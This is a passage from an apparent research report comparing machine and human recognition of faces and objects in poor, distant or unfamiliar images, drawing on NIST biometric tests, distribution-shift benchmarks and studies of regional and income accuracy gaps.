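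The improvement is large everywhere, and for the boarding gate and luggage area the best miss rate now rounds to zero. Television journalism is still hard because the people, mostly celebrities, often appear side-on and the stored photographs are also uncontrolled. A good stored photograph can partly make up for a poor probe image, but here both may be poor. Some scenes involved few people, with only 50 actors each in the arena and concourse, so these figures are less certain than NIST's results on still photographs.

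Other surveillance footage gives far worse results. On the IJB-S videos, Kim and colleagues' system succeeded in just 46 per cent of its searches at a false positive identification rate of 1 per cent, even though the gallery held only 202 people. In NIST's public-space test, the best algorithm missed 1 per cent with a gallery 24 times larger. The systems and scoring methods differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that the footage matters a great deal. "Surveillance video" can mean a clear view through a doorway or a few blurred pixels from a roof, so a supplier's accuracy figure for one is little guide to accuracy on the other.

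### Hundreds of metres away

Warm and cool air bend light differently, so moving air makes a distant face look rippled and smeared. A longer lens puts more pixels on the face but also magnifies the distortion. Cameras on masts and drones also look down steeply, so the forehead or a hat can hide much of the face.

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) therefore added long-range, elevated and outdoor footage to the test. Some of it showed cooperative people filmed through a long lens. With 48,000 people in the gallery and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Results varied widely between algorithms, as they do for border photographs. People who are not cooperating would probably be harder to recognise at every distance.

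IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a programme called BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). According to Liu, in *Biometric Recognition*, the programme ran for four and a half years. It began with seven full teams and two partial ones, kept five for the second phase, and ended with Michigan State University and the company STR. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluated five systems on video shot from up to 500 metres away and from cameras angled down by up to 30°. In one task, the systems had to identify people without any full view of the face.

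To identify people at a distance, the systems also use body shape and gait, the way a person walks. Both remain visible when the face covers only a few pixels. Clothes can disguise body shape, so one of the methods in Michigan State's system, FarSight, models the body separately from its clothing. FarSight computes separate similarity scores for face, body and gait, then fuses them into one. A simple average would let a useless face score spoil a good gait score. In a method published in 2026, a vision-language model instead selects which recognisers to run based on the clip. If the face is moderately clear, it may start with a face recogniser, check the result with a body recogniser, and stop when the two agree.

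Liu reports that FarSight placed the right person among its first 20 candidates in 63 per cent of searches in December 2022, 69 per cent in February 2024 and 83 per cent that August. Even at the August rate, a reviewer would not see the right person in one search in six. NIST's long-range tests for faces seen from masts and drones used two galleries averaging just 559 people, which are far easier to search than a national police file. A list of 20 names picked at random from a gallery of that size would include the right person nearly 4 per cent of the time.

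*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports that FarSight's verification accuracy was 34.1 percentage points higher than that of the team's preliminary system, and that misses in searches fell by 34.3 per cent at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The verification figure allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons, 1,000 times the rate NIST allows for border photographs. Many parts of the system changed, so it is unclear how much gait and body shape contributed to the gains. FarSight came first in NIST's evaluation of the BRIAR systems, according to Liguori (2026) in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*. Its results are strong for such difficult footage, but much worse than those of software at a border desk.

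### Rejecting a poor photograph

When people are cooperating, the simplest remedy for a poor picture is to take another, and software can determine when another is needed. Busch (2026), in *Biometric Sample Quality*, describes an international standard for this, ISO/IEC 29794-5, and free software called OFIQ that implements it. OFIQ finds the largest face in the picture, locates 98 landmarks on it, marks any covered areas, and then produces two kinds of result.

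- **A unified quality score** estimates how useful the picture will be for recognition. It comes from MagFace, a network trained so that clearer faces produce longer embeddings, before the usual scaling to length one. Busch's four example pictures score 84, 61, 26 and 7.
- **Component measures** identify particular faults. For an open mouth, OFIQ divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the midpoint of the eyes to the chin.

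A kiosk can reject a picture with a low unified quality score, then use the component measures to prompt the traveller to close their mouth or face the camera. Good reference pictures are especially important in a system such as the European Entry/Exit System, because one poor enrolment can cause problems at many later crossings. That system involves 29 countries and began recording travellers' faces in October 2025.

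To test a quality score, researchers discard the comparisons with the lowest-quality images and see how much the miss rate falls. If 5 per cent of genuine comparisons fail, a perfect score would be lowest for exactly those comparisons, and discarding them would cut the miss rate to zero. Discarding the same share based on a useless score would leave the rate at 5 per cent. Busch reports that OFIQ did best on this measure in NIST's tests. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) also tested how well algorithms detect specific image defects.

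Rejecting pictures can make a system look better than it is. Grother and colleagues contrast a camera that checks the face first with one that accepts everything, which never fails to capture a picture but leads to more failures in the matching software. Suppose the camera with the check rejects 40 of 1,000 travellers and the software then misses two of the other 960. The reported miss rate is 0.2 per cent, but 42 people need help. If a camera without the check led to 20 misses, the miss rate would be ten times higher, but fewer than half as many people would need help. The check is worthwhile only if most of the rejected travellers succeed on a second attempt.

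Recognition software can also often match a poor picture correctly. NIST tested pairs of pictures with head angles at least 45° apart. Grother's 5° limit on turning the head, applied strictly, would have excluded every pair, but in October 2026 the best algorithm matched 99.76 per cent of them. Rejecting them would have discarded about 400 successful matches for each miss avoided, or 25 with the median algorithm. The right cut-off for quality therefore depends on the software, and an agency should reconsider it after an upgrade.

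A more basic limit of quality scores is that each one rates a single picture, while a match depends on two. A sharp portrait can fail to match a childhood photograph of the same person, and perfect portraits of a pair of twins can be wrongly matched. For very small faces, however, a minimum quality standard has a second benefit, because it excludes pictures that might falsely match a stranger.

### Whether people do better with poor pictures

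NIST's video evaluation scored only software, and Phillips and colleagues' comparison used frontal photographs, so neither shows how well people would recognize faces in the same blurred or distant clips. With strangers' faces, software is probably still more accurate than people at moderate image quality, since people make many mistakes even with good photographs. When a face has only 12 pixels between the eyes, both may be close to guessing, though a person can say that they are guessing.

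Familiar faces are the most likely exception. A friend has seen the person from many angles, in many kinds of light and over several years, while a police gallery may hold one portrait. The friend may also recognise the person's walk or posture, the same kind of evidence BRIAR's systems try to use. But Grother gives no accuracy figures for this possible advantage, and a friend can help only once investigators know whom to ask.

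Twins are a narrower exception, since Grother adds that the image must be good enough. A blurred picture hides the moles and other small features that might tell twins apart.

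## Objects in unfamiliar images

An object classifier can fail on a clear picture that is unlike those in its training data. From 2019 onwards, researchers found that networks with good ImageNet scores lost at least 11 percentage points of accuracy, and sometimes nearly all of it, on newly collected photographs, odd camera angles and drawings. People's accuracy stayed high in the studies that measured it. Models trained on pictures from across the web have since closed much of the gap. In a 2025 laboratory test with artificially distorted images, the best models matched or beat the best people, though models and people often failed on different images.

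### Why a low average error guarantees little

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use. In the kind that matters here, the images change but the right label for each one does not. A chair photographed from above is still a chair. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, give the standard definition of this "covariate shift". If P(x) is how often an image x turns up, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for it, then

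P_training(x) ≠ P_use(x), but P_training(y | x) = P_use(y | x).

Training reduces a model's average error across the training images. Rare types of image have little effect on that average, so a model can do very badly on them and still have a low error rate. If 1 per cent of the training photographs show objects from above, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right, its error rate is 1 per cent. In a warehouse with ceiling cameras, where 60 per cent of the pictures are taken from above, the same model would have an error rate of 60 per cent.

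Theory offers only a weak guarantee. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, quote the usual result, which is that a model's accuracy cannot change by more than the distance between the two collections of images:

|accuracy in training conditions − accuracy in use| ≤ distance

One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the two collections in how common any type of image is. In the warehouse example it is 59 percentage points, which equals the accuracy lost. Unless the two collections are very similar, the limit allows almost any result, so researchers have to measure the loss by experiment.

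### Five tests built to differ from ImageNet

The smallest change came from collecting the test set again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs, which they called ImageNetV2. They used Flickr pictures from the same period and gave online workers the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of networks, and the best one dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

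The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if developers had gradually tuned their networks to the old test images, as some suspected. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that later researchers found statistical biases in how those images were selected, and estimated that the drop would be only 3.6 points without them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that people, by contrast, did about equally well on both sets.

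Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) changed the images much more in *ObjectNet*, paying nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Software on the worker's phone chose a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then displayed a tilted block for the worker to line the object up with. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 between the best and worst camera angles.

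Further training on 16 ObjectNet pictures per class raised the score of one network, ResNet-152, from 29 per cent to only 45 per cent. Seven people scored about 95 per cent in a preliminary check, but they had to say which objects were present in a scene, a slightly different task from giving one label. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticised Barbu and colleagues for giving the networks whole cluttered scenes instead of the object alone. There were also doubts about some labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them.

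*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary ImageNet photographs damaged by computer. It has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. To compare results across kinds of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures but 77 per cent as many, on average, on damaged ones, so it lost much of its advantage. They also cite an experiment by Dodge and Karam in which people coped with noise and blur better than networks did, even after the networks had trained on noisy pictures.

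Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's builders had told their workers to reject such pictures. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9 per cent of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9 per cent of the renditions. The evidence on people is indirect and comes from research, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs.

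The most dramatic result is on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, where a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17 per cent, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). The score is so low mostly because of how the builders picked the photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains that they ran another ResNet-50 on a large pool of pictures and deleted every one that it named correctly or got wrong with low confidence. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 were close to guessing, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. But other networks also did badly, including a larger one trained on ImageNet that scored only 10.2 per cent.

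### Texture and shape

Networks have trouble with unfamiliar images partly because of the cues they learn. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture, such as fur or skin pattern, while people depend more on shape. If a cat's outline is filled in with elephant skin, a person would call the picture a cat, and a network that relies on texture would call it an elephant. Texture is enough to identify the object in many ImageNet photographs, so training does little to make a network learn shape. Such a network may fail to recognize an embroidered cat, which has the right outline but no fur.

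If networks do badly on renditions because they rely on texture, training that makes texture unreliable should help. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by repainting training photographs in the styles of various artworks, which changes the textures but keeps the outlines. ResNet-50's error rate on the renditions in ImageNet-R fell from 63.9 to 58.5 per cent, while its error rate on ordinary photographs rose by one percentage point. Combining two other ways of distorting the training pictures lowered the error rate on renditions to 53.2 per cent. Prior training on ten times as many labelled photographs lowered it only from 63.9 to 62.8 per cent.

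Texture therefore matters, but the best of these networks still misclassified more than half of the renditions. Repainting raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points, which makes sense because the objects in those photographs have their normal textures.

### Accuracy on the line

Although the losses were large, they were surprisingly predictable. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a network's score was close to

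new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. Miller and colleagues went on to train more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for several other shifts, including satellite photographs from later years. For 219 models on ImageNetV2, the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect line. On smaller pictures, even simple methods from before deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, or more pictures from the same source, moved a model along the line but not off it.

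A model can therefore improve on a shifted test merely by becoming more accurate in general. To separate this from real robustness, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the distance by which a model lies above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy the line predicts from the standard test

The table works this out with Recht and colleagues' formula for one real network and two invented ones.

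| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | +0.3 points |
| Invented model A | 84.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0 |
| Invented model B | 80.0% | 68.6% | 72.0% | +3.4 points |

Model A scores higher on the new photographs, but only by as much as its ImageNet score predicts. Model B has learned something that helps with the shift itself. To lose no accuracy, it would have to score 80 per cent on both tests, an effective robustness of 11.4 points. The formula is only an approximation, since it gives negative accuracies for very weak models. Both Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues stretched the accuracy scale near 0 and 100 per cent before making their own fits.

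Taori and colleagues examined 204 models and found that most techniques meant to make networks robust did not raise accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what standard accuracy predicted. Some techniques beat the prediction only by lowering standard accuracy. For example, in a test with neighbouring video frames, networks hardened against deliberate attacks scored on average 6.7 points above the prediction, but 8.5 points below ordinary networks. The main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, but the gains over the prediction on ImageNetV2 were only about one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing.

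Taori and colleagues also concluded that robustness to artificial damage seldom carries over to natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, because distorting the training pictures had helped with real paintings and toys. But it helped little with shopfronts in another country. A method that handles one kind of shift may be useless against another, so a good score on one of these tests is weak evidence of how well a network will do on the others.

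Accuracy on standard tests does not always predict accuracy on unfamiliar images. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find breast cancer in tissue samples, then tested them on samples from a hospital that had not supplied any training images. Among networks that were 95 per cent accurate on the original hospitals' samples, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. A buyer could not have used the standard scores to tell which networks would work there. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that the models with the best standard scores do worst after the shift.

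### Training on pictures from the web

Facebook trained networks on about a billion Instagram photographs with their hashtags. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports that the largest scored 61.0 per cent on ImageNet-A, about six times the score of a network trained on ImageNet alone. The Facebook network still scored about 25 points lower on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet.

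In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match web pictures with their captions. CLIP and its successors did far better on the older shifted tests than networks trained on ImageNet, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) explain in *LAION-C*. Many current models start from this kind of training.

The objection is that these models may not have become better at handling unfamiliar images, because little in the older tests is unfamiliar to them. The web is full of blurred, foggy and badly compressed pictures, and Li and colleagues easily found examples in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed that tests based on drawings and other styles overlap with the same collection. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point earlier about Instagram, which contains plenty of artwork.

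Someone who only needs software to read foggy pictures has no reason to care whether the model has seen fog before, but it matters to anyone who expects the model to handle kinds of pictures that nobody thought to include in its training data. A fair test of that ability needs images that rarely appear on the web.

### Six distortions the web does not contain

Li and colleagues therefore invented six artificial distortions. They applied each one at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which produced about 131,000 images. These images differed more from LAION's pictures than ImageNet-C's did, scoring about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of the difference between two image collections. They then tested 58 models on the new images.

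Nineteen students took the same test in a dark laboratory cabin, with a chin rest to hold their heads still. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They could earn a small bonus for high scores. Each student judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 judgments. The practice pictures had different distortions, so that nobody could get used to the ones in the test.

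| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips shifted sideways and colours separated ("glitched") | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Each tile replaced by another picture of similar colour (mosaic) | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Squares made lighter or darker in a checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 23.4% |
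| Circles, squares and stars laid on top | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 21.2% |
| Small pieces of other photographs stuck on top | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% | 19.9% |

Random guessing would score about 6 per cent. EVA-G came first overall, averaging 67.5 per cent, followed by EVA-02, a related model that leads on ImageNet. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, averaged 54.1 per cent, about level with the best people. The distorted pictures still contained useful information, since one model's average rose from 57 to 88 per cent after Li and colleagues trained it on these exact distortions.

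The 55.2 per cent for the "best person" is the average of the top scores on the six distortions, and those scores come from several people. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each one. Each top score is based on 300 pictures and has a margin of error of five or six points, so EVA-02 and the best person are too close to separate on the first three distortions. The model's leads on the checkerboard and the geometric shapes are far too large to be chance.

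The models may have led for reasons other than seeing objects better. At the strongest settings, the shapes and the stuck-on pieces hid more than 90 per cent of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models relied on the background still showing, as one might guess "boat" from a patch of water. Some models had also learned during training to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which is good preparation for this task. Only the people had a time limit. The result is still strong evidence that networks can cope with kinds of damage they were not trained on, since models also did well on the distortions that hid nothing.

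### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers with equal scores may get entirely different images wrong. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, a person and a model agree on an image if both name it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose the person names 50 of 100 images correctly and the model names 70. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 35 and both wrong on about 15, so they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 65, κ is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.3. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

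κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45. Some images are hard for both, but a large share of the failures are not shared. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar range for older models in 2021, so the gain in accuracy has not made models fail in more human ways. The comparison is limited because κ cannot reach 1 when observers differ in accuracy, and in the example above it could be at most 0.6. Li and colleagues also showed each picture to only one person, so they could not measure how often two people fail on the same images.

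Because models and people make different mistakes, a person can catch some of a model's errors but cannot predict them by judging which pictures look difficult.

### Vision-language models in 2026

The errors of vision-language models are an example of that unpredictability. For *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Saxena, Suglia and Minervini altered pictures in 133 ways and tested 11 freely downloadable models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. Their main results are for nine of these, which scored between 85 and 91 per cent with unaltered images on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the picture. The table shows how many percentage points they lost on average when the images were altered.

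| Change to the picture | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Much darker | 1.6 points |
| Colour removed | 3.2 points |
| Flipped left to right | 6.9 points |
| Mild "glass blur", as if seen through frosted glass | 8.1 points |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 points |
| Flipped top to bottom | 10.3 points |

Most mild changes lowered a model's score by one point or less, but the worst change for each model lowered it by 26 to 34 points. The most damaging changes were strong resampling, which recalculates the pixels, and stretching the picture as if it were rubber. Larger models did not reliably handle the changes better. Glass blur did more harm at its mildest setting than at stronger ones, so an engineer cannot assume that a model will cope with a picture that looks only slightly damaged. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to position because they cut each picture into small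 patches, and moving pixels disrupts the usual patterns within each patch in a way that dimming the light does not.

Some of the accuracy losses from flipping and inverting images may not be mistakes. If a question asks what is on the left, or what colour a car is, the change alters the right answer while the answer key stays the same, so it would no longer be a covariate shift. This does not explain the losses from glass blur or resampling, which don't change the right answers.

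Losses were generally smaller on a second set of questions, MMMU-Pro, largely because the models relied more on the text and less on the images, which made them appear more robust to image damage. Removing the images lowered scores by 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro.

Lin and colleagues used unaltered pictures and looked for objects that models tend to overlook. Their test has 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object appears in a photograph, with photographs that include everyday scenes and city streets. The hard questions are about objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. GPT-4o answered 92.0 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly but only 65.1 per cent of the hard ones, and a Gemini model fell from 91.1 to 63.5 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Telling the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the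 hard questions to 73.5 per cent but cut GPT-4o's score on the ordinary ones to 78.1 per cent.

As with ImageNet-A, the way the items were selected exaggerates the drop. Lin and colleagues classed an item as hard if two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both had trouble linking the object to the picture. The 27-point loss therefore applies to objects that are hard for such models, not to a typical street scene. It would still be serious in a car, where missing a pedestrian at the edge of the picture matters as much as missing one in the middle. Most of the models in this test date from 2024, and neither test includes the leading models of late 2026, whose accuracy may drop less.

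### Where people still have an advantage

People are no longer generally better than the best models at naming the main object in a distorted picture. Models are well ahead when the lighting is patchy or something covers most of the object, and about level with people on most of the other distortions that Li and colleagues tested. The clearest exception was the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion, on which people beat every model. People are still much better than older networks. The average person scored more than twice as high as ResNet-50 on the six distortions, so an organisation that still runs such a network should not expect it to recognise objects in unfamiliar pictures as well as its staff do.

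People are probably also still better than models at answering questions about pictures that are slightly warped, resampled or seen through frosted glass, since such changes rarely stop anyone from recognising what is there. This is a judgement from everyday experience, and a comparison with the newest models could prove it wrong.

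## Objects in other countries, homes and backgrounds

Where a photograph was taken can also make an ordinary object harder for a model to recognise, even when the picture is clear. Networks make more mistakes with animals at sites missing from their training data. They also recognise household objects less well in Africa than in Europe, and less well in poor homes than in rich ones. Better models have raised accuracy everywhere but have not reliably narrowed these gaps. Retraining a small part of one network on more varied photographs cut its gap between regions by two-thirds. Some apparent mistakes in poor homes come from labels that do not fit the object.

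### How a model comes to rely on the background

Training favours any clue that lowers the error, even one that is not part of the object. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 cow photographs in a training set show cows on grass, and few other animals in the set stand on grass. A rule that uses grass alone gets 95 per cent of the cows right. Cows appear from many angles and are often half hidden, so a rule based on shape might get only 90 per cent right at this stage of training. Once the network relies on grass as the better clue, only the other 50 cows produce much error that learning shape could reduce.

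| Rule | 950 cows on grass | 50 cows elsewhere | All training cows | Cows on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The grass rule has higher average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group a model handles least well) is zero, compared with 90 per cent for the shape rule. To calculate worst-group accuracy, a tester has to know which group each picture belongs to, and collections such as ImageNet do not record where a photograph comes from.

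Real networks use both the object and its background as clues, but the background can still mislead them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed photographs of cows to a commercial service, Clarifai. It labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

### The same animals in front of a new camera

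Beery and colleagues measured the effect of background on recognition using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the view. The researchers used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

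| What the network used | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole pictures, most confident answer from a burst of up to five | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Animal cropped out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animals, most confident answer from the burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping out most of the background cut the difference in error rate between known and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. The background therefore probably accounts for much of the extra error at new sites, although cropping also makes the task easier at every site. Even with cropping, the error rate at new sites was more than double that at known sites. The lighting, the camera and its angle also differed at new sites. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the extra error.

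More pictures from the same sites helped only a little. Training on all the pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites by about three percentage points. By a rough estimate, the network needed 10,000 training pictures of a species to do as well at new sites as it did at known sites with 500.

Detecting an animal was easier than identifying it. Software that only drew boxes around animals did about as well at new sites as at known ones if it could use the whole burst of pictures. Beery, Morris and Yang therefore proposed in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) that biologists first use a general animal detector, then train a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from their own region.

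Current vision-language models also rely on the setting. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested 40 freely available models. They digitally erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually surround it, and asked each model whether the object was there. They then subtracted the model's error on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same picture, to allow for models that tend to answer yes to everything. Models that relied more on the scene also more often reported absent objects as present in unedited photographs, such as a remote control in a room with a television. Ordinary tests, which ask about random objects, would not have identified these models. Across 18 models, the ranking on those questions was almost unrelated to the ranking on questions about objects the scene suggests.

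### Household objects around the world

The best-known evidence of regional gaps comes from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs that records each family's country and income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used it to test the cloud services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, plus one research network. The photographs showed 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. A system succeeded on a photograph if human judges accepted any of its first five labels.

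All six systems did worse in poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for families living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food.

Dollar Street has few poor European homes and few rich African ones, so the effects of region and income are hard to separate. Its photographs also vary in quality. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled the photography more tightly. They paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, which produced 61,940 images. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture.

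CLIP, the early vision-language model, recognised 85.8 per cent of the objects in Europe and 78.7 per cent in Africa, with the other four regions in between. The gaps were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95 per cent of stoves in the Americas but 67 per cent in East Asia. It recognised over 88 per cent of fences in Europe but only about 60 per cent in Africa and Southeast Asia. It also tended to mistake Asian houses for religious buildings.

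### Whether better models have narrowed the gap

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models, from old networks to large versions of CLIP. The strongest model scored an average of 63 percentage points higher than the weakest on ObjectNet and two collections of drawings and other renditions, but only 19 points higher on Dollar Street.

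On Dollar Street, accuracy improved almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones, so the gap between them more than tripled. Part of that growth is to be expected, because a model that recognises almost nothing in either region has almost no gap. Between a typical ResNet and the best CLIP model, the gap grew only from 14.5 to 17.0 points. On GeoDE, better ImageNet scores did not predict a wider or narrower gap.

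The scoring also made Dollar Street look harder than it is. Richards and colleagues converted its household labels into ImageNet classes, and some conversions were poor. "Toys", for example, became "toyshop".

Far more training data has not solved the problem either. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models of three sizes on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion web images. Each model trained for the same number of steps, repeating images if the collection was small. The table gives the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, between income groups on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE.

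| Model | Dollar Street, 1 billion images | Dollar Street, 100 billion | GeoDE, 1 billion | GeoDE, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that enlarging the collection from 10 to 100 billion images reduces disparities. Their figures support this for GeoDE, but on Dollar Street only the small model improved noticeably. The extra data did make models better at guessing which country a Dollar Street photograph came from, with the medium model's accuracy rising from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. Models can therefore learn what homes in a country look like without learning to name the objects in them equally well.

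*STAMP* (2026), the newest study, found a similar pattern. On 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, better models were more accurate for every income group, but their accuracy rose by more percentage points on photographs of richer homes. These studies mostly cover research models, so the gaps could be smaller in the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Why accuracy is lower in some homes

Objects with the same name can look very different. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to compare about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and mark the differences. The annotators marked an unusual texture in 10.2 per cent of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0 per cent from high-income homes. This mark was 88 per cent more common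 among the pictures CLIP got wrong than among all pictures. Accuracy fell about three times as much for the kinds of object that varied most between income groups, such as roofs, as for those that varied least.

This evidence is partly circular, because the "typical" pictures were those that an older network had recognised most confidently. The marks therefore partly measure how much a picture differs from those that networks already recognise easily.

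Some objects are harder to recognize in an unusual setting. DeVries and colleagues give the example of toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Gustafson and colleagues found that unusual backgrounds were about twice as common in the pictures of African bathrooms and showers that CLIP got wrong as in pictures in general.

Worse photographs explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Dark lighting and partly hidden objects were more common among CLIP's mistakes on photographs from low-income homes, but image resolution had almost no relationship with accuracy. GeoDE's rules excluded dim and obstructed pictures, and CLIP still did seven points worse on its pictures from Africa than on those from Europe.

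In other cases the label is the problem. Dollar Street labels pictures by the purpose an object serves, so a clay pot that keeps food cool can appear under "refrigerator". A model that correctly answers "pot" gets no credit. The annotators disputed the label on 18.1 per cent of the pictures. When Gustafson and colleagues showed the disputed pictures to more people, those from the region where the picture was taken rejected the label about as often as outsiders (49 against 47 per cent). Many of these labels therefore seem unsuitable even to local people.

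*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) puts the average mismatch between label and object at 38 per cent, but it relied on AI models to name the objects and find the mismatches. In one example, a family in Malawi cleans their teeth with charcoal, which Dollar Street labels "toothpaste". Poorly fitting labels probably inflate the gap on Dollar Street. They are less likely to explain the gap on GeoDE, where contributors photographed objects to match a given name and staff checked every picture.

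### What the remedies achieved

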